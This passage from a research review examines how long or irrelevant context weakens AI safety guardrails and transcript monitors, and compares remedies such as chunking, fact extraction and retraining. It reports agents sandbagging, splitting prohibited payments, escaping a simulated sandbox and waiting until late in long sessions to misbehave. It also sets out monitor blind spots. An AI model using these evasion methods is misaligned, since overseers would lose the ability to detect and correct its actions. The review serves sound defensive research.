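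The easiest remedy is to tell the judge what to ignore. She et al. rewrote their guardrails' instructions to explain that the user's message might contain retrieved documents, which the guardrail should ignore. The new instructions lowered the flip rate of all five guardrails when they judged replies, but of only three when they judged requests. On requests, a larger share of the flips was negative for four of the five, so fewer flips did not necessarily mean fewer misses.

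Another change to the grading prompt's wording had a much larger effect. Besides tone-only remarks, Zhou and colleagues tested additions that assert something, such as an opening sentence that declines the request and presents the rest of the harmful reply as hypothetical. This sentence flipped GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 58 of the 291 harmful replies it had caught, or 19.9%. With a second grading prompt, which told the model to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content, the same sentence flipped only 1.7%.

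The first prompt already included a warning that a reply which refuses and then supplies the details is unsafe. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the warning was not enough and that the shorter, content-only prompt closed the gap. The two prompts differ in several ways, so the test doesn't show which words mattered. It also covered only one model. The second prompt did slightly worse on refusals. A closing lecture about the dangers of the topic turned 2.3% of its correct verdicts into false alarms, compared with 0.4% for the first prompt.

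Running the same judge repeatedly helps less than improving the prompt. With the first prompt, a majority vote over three runs lowered the flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%, at three times the cost. A vote among different judges looks more promising, because the same sentence flipped just 0.7% of Qwen-Plus's correct verdicts and 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. If all three models voted, the majority verdict could flip only where Qwen's or Claude's did, on about 1% of replies. Zhou and colleagues suggest such panels but did not test one.

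Martin and Roger inserted a reminder after every tool call in long transcripts, telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. The reminders helped monitors catch obviously malicious commands. They didn't help with the subtler harm in MonitorBench with 300,000 tokens of harmless text on either side, because a reminder can direct attention to a command without helping the monitor see why it is harmful.

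### More reasoning

The gains from longer reasoning varied widely between studies. When She et al. switched gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort, its flip rate fell by only about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 points on replies. A smaller share of the flips on requests was negative at high effort, but the model still missed more harmful requests with documents than without them.

Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains in their question-answering tests. When they asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step before answering, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and its worst-tail loss fell from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, the worst-tail loss fell only from 11.8 to 7.6.

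Much of the difference probably arises because GPT-4.1 began with no instruction to reason, whereas gpt-oss-120B was already reasoning a little. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within a single model. GPT-5.4 became much steadier when it went from no reasoning to low effort, which used about 120 tokens per question. High effort used more than 500 tokens, but worst-tail loss was no lower than at medium effort.

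High effort also reduced some kinds of error more than others. It nearly eliminated GPT-5.4's calculation errors, but the model still sometimes answered the wrong question or applied the wrong rule. A safety judge mostly applies rules, so it may benefit less than these averages suggest.

More reasoning usually helped Martin and Roger's monitors too, but not always. It also isn't enough to protect a guardrail on long texts. The guardrails that Chen and colleagues tested included two that write out their reasoning, GuardReasoner and Nvidia's Nemotron reasoning model. As texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, GuardReasoner's unsafe recall fell from 88% to 45% and Nemotron's fell from 77% to 15%.

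Reasoning can also do harm. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20B reached its token limit before giving a verdict in about 20% of cases, so She and colleagues left it out of their results. Irrelevant text can also shorten reasoning. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B at high effort averaged 2,041 reasoning tokens without irrelevant context and 1,631 with it.

### Splitting the text into chunks

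If harmless text dilutes a harmful passage, a judge should do better when it reads less text at once. Chen and colleagues cut each text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, had the guardrail judge each chunk separately, and marked the whole text unsafe if any chunk was unsafe. The method works with any guardrail, including closed models. The table shows averages for six guardrails.

| | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
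|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, whole text | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| F1, chunks of 512 words | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| F1, chunks of 64 words | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| False positive rate, chunks of 512 words | 14% | 17% | 22% | 35% |
| False positive rate, chunks of 64 words | 22% | 31% | 44% | 75% |

When texts are split into chunks, F1 hardly falls as text length increases. But F1 can be high here even when guardrails flag many harmless texts, because 58% of the texts are unsafe. A guardrail that marked every text unsafe would score 0.73. With 64-word chunks, the guardrails flagged three quarters of the longest harmless texts and still scored 0.76.

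Chen and colleagues recommend a more careful version, in which the guardrail first checks the whole text and keeps any "unsafe" verdict. Otherwise, it usually checks the text again in chunks, whose size depends on the text's length and on whether it is a request or a reply. On texts not used to choose the chunk sizes, this raised average F1 from 0.65 to 0.82, but it also raised the false positive rate from 17% to 29%. These figures and the reported precision imply that recall on unsafe texts rose from roughly 53% to 84%.

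Whether that is a good trade depends on how common unsafe texts are. If 100 of 10,000 texts were unsafe, the guardrails would catch about 30 more of them and raise about 1,240 more false alarms. They would also process 1.4 times as many tokens for the shortest texts and 2.9 times as many for the longest.

Averaged over five test sets, the gain was 40 points for each of two Nvidia Nemotron guardrails, 2 points for Qwen3Guard-Gen and zero for PolyGuard. Part of the improvement probably comes from repairing unreadable answers. On one set of long replies, the false positive rate fell slightly, although the procedure never overrules an "unsafe" verdict. This is probably because an unreadable answer to a harmless text counts as a false alarm, and some of these answers became readable when the guardrail saw less text.

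False alarms may be more common in ordinary use than in this test, because most chunks here were filler that guardrails had already marked safe.

### Chunks of real agent transcripts

A small experiment in 2026 tested chunking on MALT, a collection of agent transcripts from the AI evaluation group METR. The 553 transcripts were up to 150,000 tokens long. In 260 of them, the agent sandbagged in some form, meaning it deliberately did worse than it could. Most of these agents had followed an instruction to do so, which the experimenters removed before the monitor read the transcript.

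The monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each transcript from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50. It read each transcript once as a whole and once in chunks of 20 messages, taking the highest chunk score. Of the cases missed in the whole reading, the chunked reading caught about 93% of those where the agent solved only part of a problem, 86% of those where it imitated a weaker model, and 45% of those where it refused to work. The whole reading caught only one transcript that the chunked reading missed.

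Chunking improved sabotage detection only slightly. Neither method caught any of the 53 transcripts in which the agent reasoned about things the task did not require, or any of the 17 in which it gave up early. Chunking can't help if the monitor fails to recognise the behaviour even in a short chunk.

The chunked monitor raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless transcripts, which suggests its false-alarm rate is below about 1%. This is much better than the guardrails' results, but it comes from one monitor, one chunk size and one kind of misconduct. It still shows that chunking can help with natural transcripts, without artificial padding.

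### How false alarms add up

Every chunk gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. If the false positive rate is *p* per chunk and errors in different chunks are independent, the rate for a harmless transcript of *n* chunks is:

False positive rate for the transcript = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

An 800,000-token transcript splits into 40 chunks of 20,000 tokens. With a false positive rate of 1% per chunk, the monitor would flag 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33% of harmless transcripts if errors were independent. Errors within a session are often correlated, because an unusual but legitimate task may look suspicious in many chunks, and this would make the rate lower than 33%.

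Bringing it back to 1% would require a false positive rate of about 0.025% per chunk, and the stricter threshold would lower recall. If the scores of harmful and harmless chunks follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful chunks at a false positive rate of 1% would catch only 55% at 0.025%.

*AprielGuard* contains an example of this problem. One guardrail in its comparison, Meta's small detector of manipulative prompts, can read only 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers split longer texts into overlapping chunks and used the highest chunk score. The detector wrongly flagged 17% of attack-free texts in the standard benchmarks, but 71% in a set of agent workflows of up to 32,000 tokens. The workflows differ from the benchmarks in more than length, so chunking may not explain the whole increase.

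A second check of the flagged chunks could remove many false alarms. In Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code, the slower stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions the fast filter had flagged. If a second stage did equally well on chunks, the 33% in the example would fall to about 2%. But Anthropic's slower stage also cleared about 11% of the dangerous actions the filter had flagged.

### Harm that no single chunk contains

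Chunking works only if at least one chunk contains enough evidence to justify an alarm. In one of Yang and colleagues' banking scenarios, an agent splits a prohibited large transfer into three payments of $3,100, with harmless messages in between. If each payment falls into a different chunk, the monitor reviews three ordinary payments separately and misses the total.

The same problem arises with weak clues. Suppose a session contains ten odd steps, each twice as likely in a malicious session as in an honest one. If the clues are independent, they multiply the odds of malice by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A monitor that sees one step per chunk can only double the odds for each chunk, and taking the highest score over all chunks doesn't combine the clues.

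A chunk can also cause a false alarm by leaving out the text that makes an action legitimate, such as an earlier permission. Including the user's messages in every chunk would help with permissions, but not with facts that the agent found in a file or a tool result.

Even a short harmful passage can be split between two chunks. Chen and colleagues used chunks that did not overlap, so a boundary would cut a randomly placed 100-word passage about 77% of the time with 128-word chunks and 19% of the time with 512-word chunks. Overlapping chunks avoid most such cuts, but they increase the number of chunks, which requires more computation and produces more false alarms.

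### Checking again as the transcript grows

Martin and Roger also tested repeated checks that keep the earlier context. The monitor reads the transcript up to a certain action, then reads it again from the beginning up to a later one. Monitors find actions more easily at the end of the text, and each new action is there during one of the checks. More frequent checks caught more harmful actions.

Unlike a chunk, each reading includes everything the agent has done so far, so the monitor can still connect an action to an earlier permission or add up several payments. However, the monitor rereads the beginning many times. Checking a transcript of 800,000 tokens after every 20,000 takes 40 readings totaling 16.4 million tokens, about 20 times as many as a single reading. Reusing stored computation for the unchanged beginning would reduce the work. To save calls, the researchers also considered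 checking only a sample of the actions, but the monitor may then see a harmful action only after much more text has followed it.

Repeated checks, like chunks, could increase false alarms. Successive readings overlap heavily, so their errors are probably far from independent, but an operator should still measure the false positive rate per session rather than per check.

### Recording the facts before judging them

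Yang and colleagues split the monitor's work into two steps. One model reads the whole transcript and writes a factual record of the relevant events, such as payments, recipients and restrictions, without judging them. A second model reads only this record, compares it with safety rules and gives a suspicion score.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this raised the suspicion gap from about zero to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation in transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens. The gap for payments that broke a restriction improved in all seven models. The neutral wording of the first step also prevented the refusals over apparent money laundering.

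However, the comparison favours the new method. The researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each of the four kinds of violation, but gave the ordinary monitor only a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour, so some of the improvement may come from telling the model what to look for. A fairer test would give the ordinary monitor the same hints. In real use, an operator doesn't know in advance which violation will occur, so they would need either a more general record or several extractions, each reading the whole transcript.

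The record can also leave out what makes an event alarming. When an agent split a large payment into smaller ones, the neutral record sometimes made the pattern look routine, and the second model gave it a lower suspicion score. In another scenario, the agent pays an email address that differs from the right one by a single letter. If the first model silently corrects the spelling in its record, the second cannot detect the fraud.

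The first model still has to be skilled enough to find the relevant facts in a long text. The weakest model in the study, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex violations.

### Changing the model itself

Chen and colleagues' other remedy sharpens the attention of the few heads that give more weight to harmful passages than to filler. It changes the weight of a token with relevance score *s* from exp(*s*) to exp(*s*/*τ*), with *τ* between 0 and 1. Setting *τ* to 0.5 squares the ratio between any two weights. In the earlier toy calculation with 32,000 filler tokens, this raises the weight of each needle token from 20 to 400 times that of a filler token, and the needle's share of attention from 3% to 38%.

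Sharpening doesn't require locating the harmful passage, because it amplifies whatever the head already attends to most. Average F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.76, and the false positive rate from 17% to 22%. These figures imply that unsafe recall rose from roughly 53% to 71%, much more than the 6.4 points that Chen and colleagues gained by multiplying the last token's attention to the needle by eight. Sharpening acts at every token, not just the last, which may explain the difference.

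Sharpening uses 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as a single reading, fewer than chunking uses on long texts. But it recovers less of the loss. At 32,768 words, its best setting reached an average F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.78 for chunking. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so operators who rent a closed model can't use it.

Further training is the other option. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on transcripts of up to 65,000 tokens in which they had planted one-line attacks. The model became much better at a very similar test, but showed no statistically significant improvement on MonitorBench transcripts preceded by harmless text. It had probably learned to notice commands that looked out of place, which helps little when a harmful action fits in with the surrounding work.

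They also tried a task without attacks, in which the model checked long, computer-generated records, such as a company's spending log, against rules about who needed approval for which purchase. This helped slightly with planted commands but made the model worse on MonitorBench, and more varied logs did not help. The similar test still suggests that models can learn to search long texts better than they do now, but it is hard to find training examples that teach this in general.

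AprielGuard, ServiceNow's guardrail with 8 billion parameters, is the most encouraging case. Its makers trained it on about 328,000 synthetic examples, including conversations and agent workflows of up to 32,000 tokens. On their own set of 4,326 agent workflows, it had much higher recall than other guardrails with similarly few false alarms:

| | Recall, unsafe content | False positive rate | Recall, attacks | False positive rate |
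|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 77% | 2% | 91% | 1% |
| AprielGuard with written reasoning | 67% | 2% | 84% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 46% | 2% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 25% | 2% | 13% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23% | 5% | 18% | 8% |

AprielGuard and the strict version of Qwen3Guard had the same F1, 0.88, on public benchmarks for unsafe content, so AprielGuard's lead on agent workflows doesn't come from recognising unsafe content better in general. It may come from training on long texts, training on workflows, or ServiceNow having designed both the training data and the test. Written reasoning lowered recall, as it did in ServiceNow's test on long documents.

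### The remedies compared

The studies used different judges, texts and measures, so the sizes of the gains below can't be compared directly.

| Remedy | Measured gain | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore documents | Fewer flips for all five guardrails on replies, three of five on requests | Almost none | Larger share of negative flips for four of five guardrails on requests |
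| Content-only grading prompt | Flip rate for one added sentence down from 19.9% to 1.7% | Almost none | Tested on one model; slightly more false alarms after a lecture |
| Reminders in the transcript | More obvious commands caught | A few tokens per tool call | No help with subtle harm |
| More reasoning | GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro down from 4.3 to 1.3 points | Often hundreds of tokens per verdict | Levels off quickly; lowered AprielGuard's recall |
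| Chunks | Average F1 of six guardrails up from 0.65 to 0.82 | 1.4 to 2.9 times the tokens; false positive rate up from 17% to 29% | Harm spread over several chunks |
| Repeated checks of the growing transcript | More harmful actions caught with more frequent checks | About 20 times the tokens for 40 checks | More chances for a false alarm |
| Factual record, then judgment | Suspicion gap up from about zero to more than 1.5 points | At least one extra call; a prompt for each kind of violation | The record can hide the warning signs |
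| Sharpened attention | Average F1 of six guardrails up from 0.65 to 0.76 | 1.5 to 1.8 times the tokens; false positive rate up from 17% to 22% | Needs access to the model's internals; recovers less on long texts |
| Training on planted commands | Large gain on a very similar test | Further training | No clear gain on subtler harm |
| Training a guardrail on long inputs | 77% of unsafe agent workflows caught, compared with at most 46% for the three other guardrails shown above | A new guardrail and training set | Tested on long texts only by its maker |

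## How much can one rely on a judge with this weakness?

None of these remedies removes the weakness, and developers already rely on monitors every day.

### How developers use monitors

Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview describes two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, that review how the company's staff use agents. One reads only the agent's latest output, including its reasoning. The other also reads everything that came before, so it has to handle long transcripts. This second monitor checks a quarter of the steps in which an agent takes an action in one of the most common agent programs, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. A later stage discards 95% of its flags and summarises the most worrying of the rest. Researchers also read about 50 transcripts a week themselves.

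The sampling rate matters because monitors detect an action most easily when little text follows it. If actions are sampled at random, a monitor that runs on 25% of them has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of running on a harmful action or one of the next nine, compared with 2% for a monitor that runs on 0.2%.

Several known failures had causes other than irrelevant context. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the later stage did not pass them on to researchers. Anthropic attributes this to that stage's focus on more dangerous behaviour. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's analysis, notes that the cybersecurity incidents behind a higher risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended monitoring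 to most other internal use of agents.

AISI's December tests point to other weaknesses. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and can leave things out of their written reasoning when told to. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that when Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest simulated sandbox, it got out unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor in that test saw only the model's actions.

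In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They relied only on the company's internal report.

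### What Anthropic reports about length

The April document includes results for transcripts with added harmless text. The results cover two versions of the monitor that reads the whole transcript, one that answers immediately and one that reasons in writing first.

| Share of transcripts flagged | Immediate answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MonitorBench's hard cases | 90% | 87% |
| The same, with 200,000 harmless tokens before | 68% | 63% |
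| The same, with 200,000 before and 200,000 after | 5% | 32% |
| Internal test set, with 200,000 before | 81% | 87% |
| Internal test set, with 400,000 before | 77% | 87% |
| Real internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

On MonitorBench, adding text before the harmful session roughly tripled the miss rate, from 10% to 32% without reasoning and from 13% to 37% with it. Adding text on both sides raised the miss rate to 95% without reasoning and 68% with it. Anthropic points out that text on both sides is less like its actual use of the monitor, which runs many times during a session.

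The monitors read only 20 MonitorBench transcripts, three times each, so the small differences between the two versions mean little. The version with reasoning also flagged three times as much real traffic, which may explain part of its advantage on the other tests. The table contains no false positive rates for the lengthened transcripts and no result for the full internal set without added text.

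### What a score on short transcripts is worth

Suppose a monitor misses 2% of harmful actions in short transcripts. If its miss rate rose by the factor of 2 to 30 that Martin and Roger measured, it would miss 4% to 60% after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

Those figures affect how far one can trust that an unflagged session is harmless. Suppose one session in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor flags 1% of harmless sessions. With a miss rate of 2%, about one unflagged session in 50,000 is harmful. With a miss rate of 60%, about one in 1,650 is, which is only about 40% below the original rate.

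Most operators have a mix of short and long sessions. If *m* is the miss rate in short transcripts, *k* the factor for long ones and *w* the share of harmful actions that occur in long ones, then:

Overall miss rate = *m* × [1 + *w*(*k* − 1)]

| Harmful actions in long transcripts | Overall misses, factor 2 | Overall misses, factor 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 31% |
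| 69% | 3.4% | 42% |
| 100% | 4.0% | 60% |

The share *w* is a share of harmful actions, not of sessions. If only 10% of sessions are long but each contains 20 times as many actions as a short one, and every action is equally likely to be harmful, 69% of the harmful actions occur in long sessions. An operator who counts sessions would use the 10% row and expect a miss rate of at most 7.8% instead of 42%.

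Martin and Roger point out that a misaligned agent that can't normally evade the monitor could wait until late in a long session to misbehave. The last row applies to such an agent, however rare long sessions are.

### Why the factors may not transfer

The factor by which added text multiplies a monitor's miss rate depends on how high that rate was to begin with. In a simple model, a monitor's scores for harmful transcripts follow a bell curve, and added text lowers all of them by the same amount. A drop of 2.3 standard deviations raises the miss rate from 2% to 60%, a factor of 30. The same drop raises a miss rate from 10% to 85%, a factor of 8.5, or from 0.5% to 39%, a factor of 79. Multiplying another monitor's miss rate by 30 could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the effect of added text.

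Detection also depends on the kind of harm. The factors come from transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. On Anthropic's internal test set, which includes reckless actions and synthetic scheming, the monitor with written reasoning caught 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 tokens of preceding context. On MonitorBench, nearly the same monitor caught only 63% with 200,000. The factors also apply to a single reading of a finished transcript, so they may overstate how much a monitor misses when it checks a session as it grows.

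### When longer answers change a model's safety score

Length can also distort comparisons between models. If a grader judges the outputs, the share that it marks unsafe is:

Share marked unsafe = true rate × unsafe recall + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Suppose two chatbots both give harmful replies 20% of the time. One writes about 256 words per reply and the other 1,024, with any harmful content confined to a short passage. With the error rates that Chen and colleagues measured at those two lengths, three graders would give these scores:

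| Share of replies marked unsafe | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.5% | 10.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 31.9% | 32.6% |
| Nvidia's Nemotron Guard V3 | 26.6% | 34.6% |

Llama Guard 3 rates the chatbot with long replies as much safer than the other chatbot, while Nemotron Guard V3 rates it as more dangerous. With Llama Guard 3, the chatbot with long replies would have to give harmful replies 46% of the time to score as badly as the other chatbot does at 20%.

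The error rates come from harmful passages among Wikipedia text, so the effect on real replies may be smaller, particularly when a long reply is harmful throughout. Researchers can check by having people label a sample of outputs at each length. This gives the grader's error rates for that length, and the formula then yields the true rate:

True rate = (share marked unsafe − false positive rate) / (unsafe recall − false positive rate)

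The correction becomes unreliable when recall is close to the false positive rate, because small errors in either then have a large effect.

Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code sessions raises the same question, because the grader found serious harm less often in sessions with the automatic check than in those with human approval. If false alarms are negligible, missed harm could explain the whole gap only if the grader's recall in the automatic sessions was 38% of its recall in the others. Recall could fall that much in very long transcripts, but the comparison doesn't show that it did.

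### The case for relying on monitors anyway

Added text barely affects some judges. The guardrail gpt-oss-safeguard-20B kept most of its recall on long texts, and Anthropic's monitor with written reasoning did equally well at both lengths on the internal test set. But the same monitor's results on MonitorBench show that a judge unaffected by added text on one kind of harm may still be affected on another.

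Human review is also weak. An 800,000-token transcript contains roughly 600,000 words, so at 240 words a minute a person would need almost 42 hours to read it once. People also miss dangerous actions in much easier conditions, as Anthropic's paid testers did when approving an agent's commands one at a time. That experiment didn't test long records, so it doesn't show whether an attentive expert would beat a monitor at finding harm in one. Without a monitor, though, most long transcripts would realistically go unread.

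Several checks can catch what one misses, but they help less if they tend to miss the same cases. If a monitor misses 60% of harmful actions and its errors are independent across checks, all three of three checks will miss only 0.6³ ≈ 22% of them. If it instead always misses half of the actions and misses the other half 20% of the time, a single check still misses 60%, but three checks together miss about 50%.

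Combining different judges may work better. When Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy, any two judges rarely changed their verdicts on the same items, and in the question-answering tests of Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, the effects of irrelevant text on different models were uncorrelated. However, these studies compare which verdicts change, not which harmful actions judges miss altogether. All 15 of Chen and colleagues' guardrail set-ups lost recall as texts grew longer, and subtle harm is probably hard for every judge to detect. It is therefore too optimistic to assume that judges make independent errors on long transcripts.

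There is some direct evidence that an extra layer helps. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026), Claude assessed each conversation for misuse right after responding. At a 1% false positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and it also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The 78% measures agreement, not unsafe recall, because it leaves out harm that both systems missed.

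A human check can also catch what an AI misses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-run search that overlooked a set of test transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Staff found the set while preparing files for METR, and it contained a fourth break-in to a real company's systems.

Adding layers helps only if any one of them can raise the alarm. When a later stage can dismiss flags, as in Anthropic's pipeline, the harmful transcripts it dismisses add to those the monitor missed. In a test with five planted transcripts, that stage forwarded four, but with so few transcripts its true forwarding rate could be anywhere from 28% to more than 99%. If the rate is 80%, a monitor that catches 87% of harmful transcripts gets only 70% of them to the researchers, and one that catches 63% gets 50% to them.

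Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably attack more than once, giving the monitor several chances to catch it. A monitor with a 40% chance of catching each attack would catch at least one of three independent attacks 78% of the time. Even a model that set its attack rate to maximize the chance of exactly one attack would, over many opportunities, make either none or several about 63% of the time. But that 63% includes a 37% chance of no attack. If such a model does attack, there is a 58% chance that it attacks only once.

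Repeated chances to catch an attack don't help if the monitor never detects the method. The best attack that a METR employee found against Anthropic's monitor was caught about 0% of the time. Detection after the fact also comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. Monitors on long transcripts are therefore more useful for finding recurring, recoverable misbehaviour than for guaranteeing that a particular session was safe.

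### What a credible test should report

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Better tests would help, and a prototype that METR published in January 2026 is a good model for some of them. METR gave agents an ordinary task, such as a machine-learning exercise, and a secret side task, such as installing a package with a known security hole. A monitor then estimated the probability that the agent had done something other than the ordinary task.

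METR set the threshold for each pair of agent and monitor so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs, which makes the miss rates comparable. But with 120 innocent runs, only about six determine the threshold. When METR accounted for the resulting uncertainty, confidence intervals that had been at most about 10 points wide sometimes grew to about 50. If the threshold were set to flag 1% of innocent runs, it would take 600 of them to have six flagged.

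A test of a monitor on long sessions should cover the session lengths expected in use, with the same harmful actions at every length. It should report misses and false alarms for each length at the threshold the operator will use. Repeating the analysis with the threshold reset for each length would show how much of any change comes from greater leniency and how much from a real loss of accuracy.

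Researchers should also test each harmful action at early, middle and late positions in the transcript, and report how much text follows it before the monitor runs. If a monitor checks a growing transcript, they should test the whole schedule of checks.

Repeated runs show how much an operator can gain by having the monitor read a transcript again. Anthropic ran its MonitorBench test three times, but an average would be the same whether the monitor missed the same third of transcripts every time or a different third on each run. Publishing the share of transcripts it missed in all three runs would show which happened.

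Cases that a judge fails to score also need to be counted separately. In its test, METR assigned a suspicion score of zero to transcripts that exceeded the monitor's context window. This affected 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7% for DeepSeek R1. METR also compared the monitors on only the runs that all of them could read, but these were shorter and probably easier.

METR's staff read the monitors' explanations and found that monitors often detected the side task but didn't rate it suspicious enough to flag. Tests should separate these cases from ones where the monitor missed the side task. Shorter inputs may help when a monitor misses the side task, but misjudging it calls for better instructions or a better model.

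Anyone reporting a test should state what the monitor could read. When GPT-5 was the agent, letting the monitor read its reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. METR first reported these figures as 39% and 92% and corrected them twice after publication, which is a good reason to publish the individual verdicts along with the averages.
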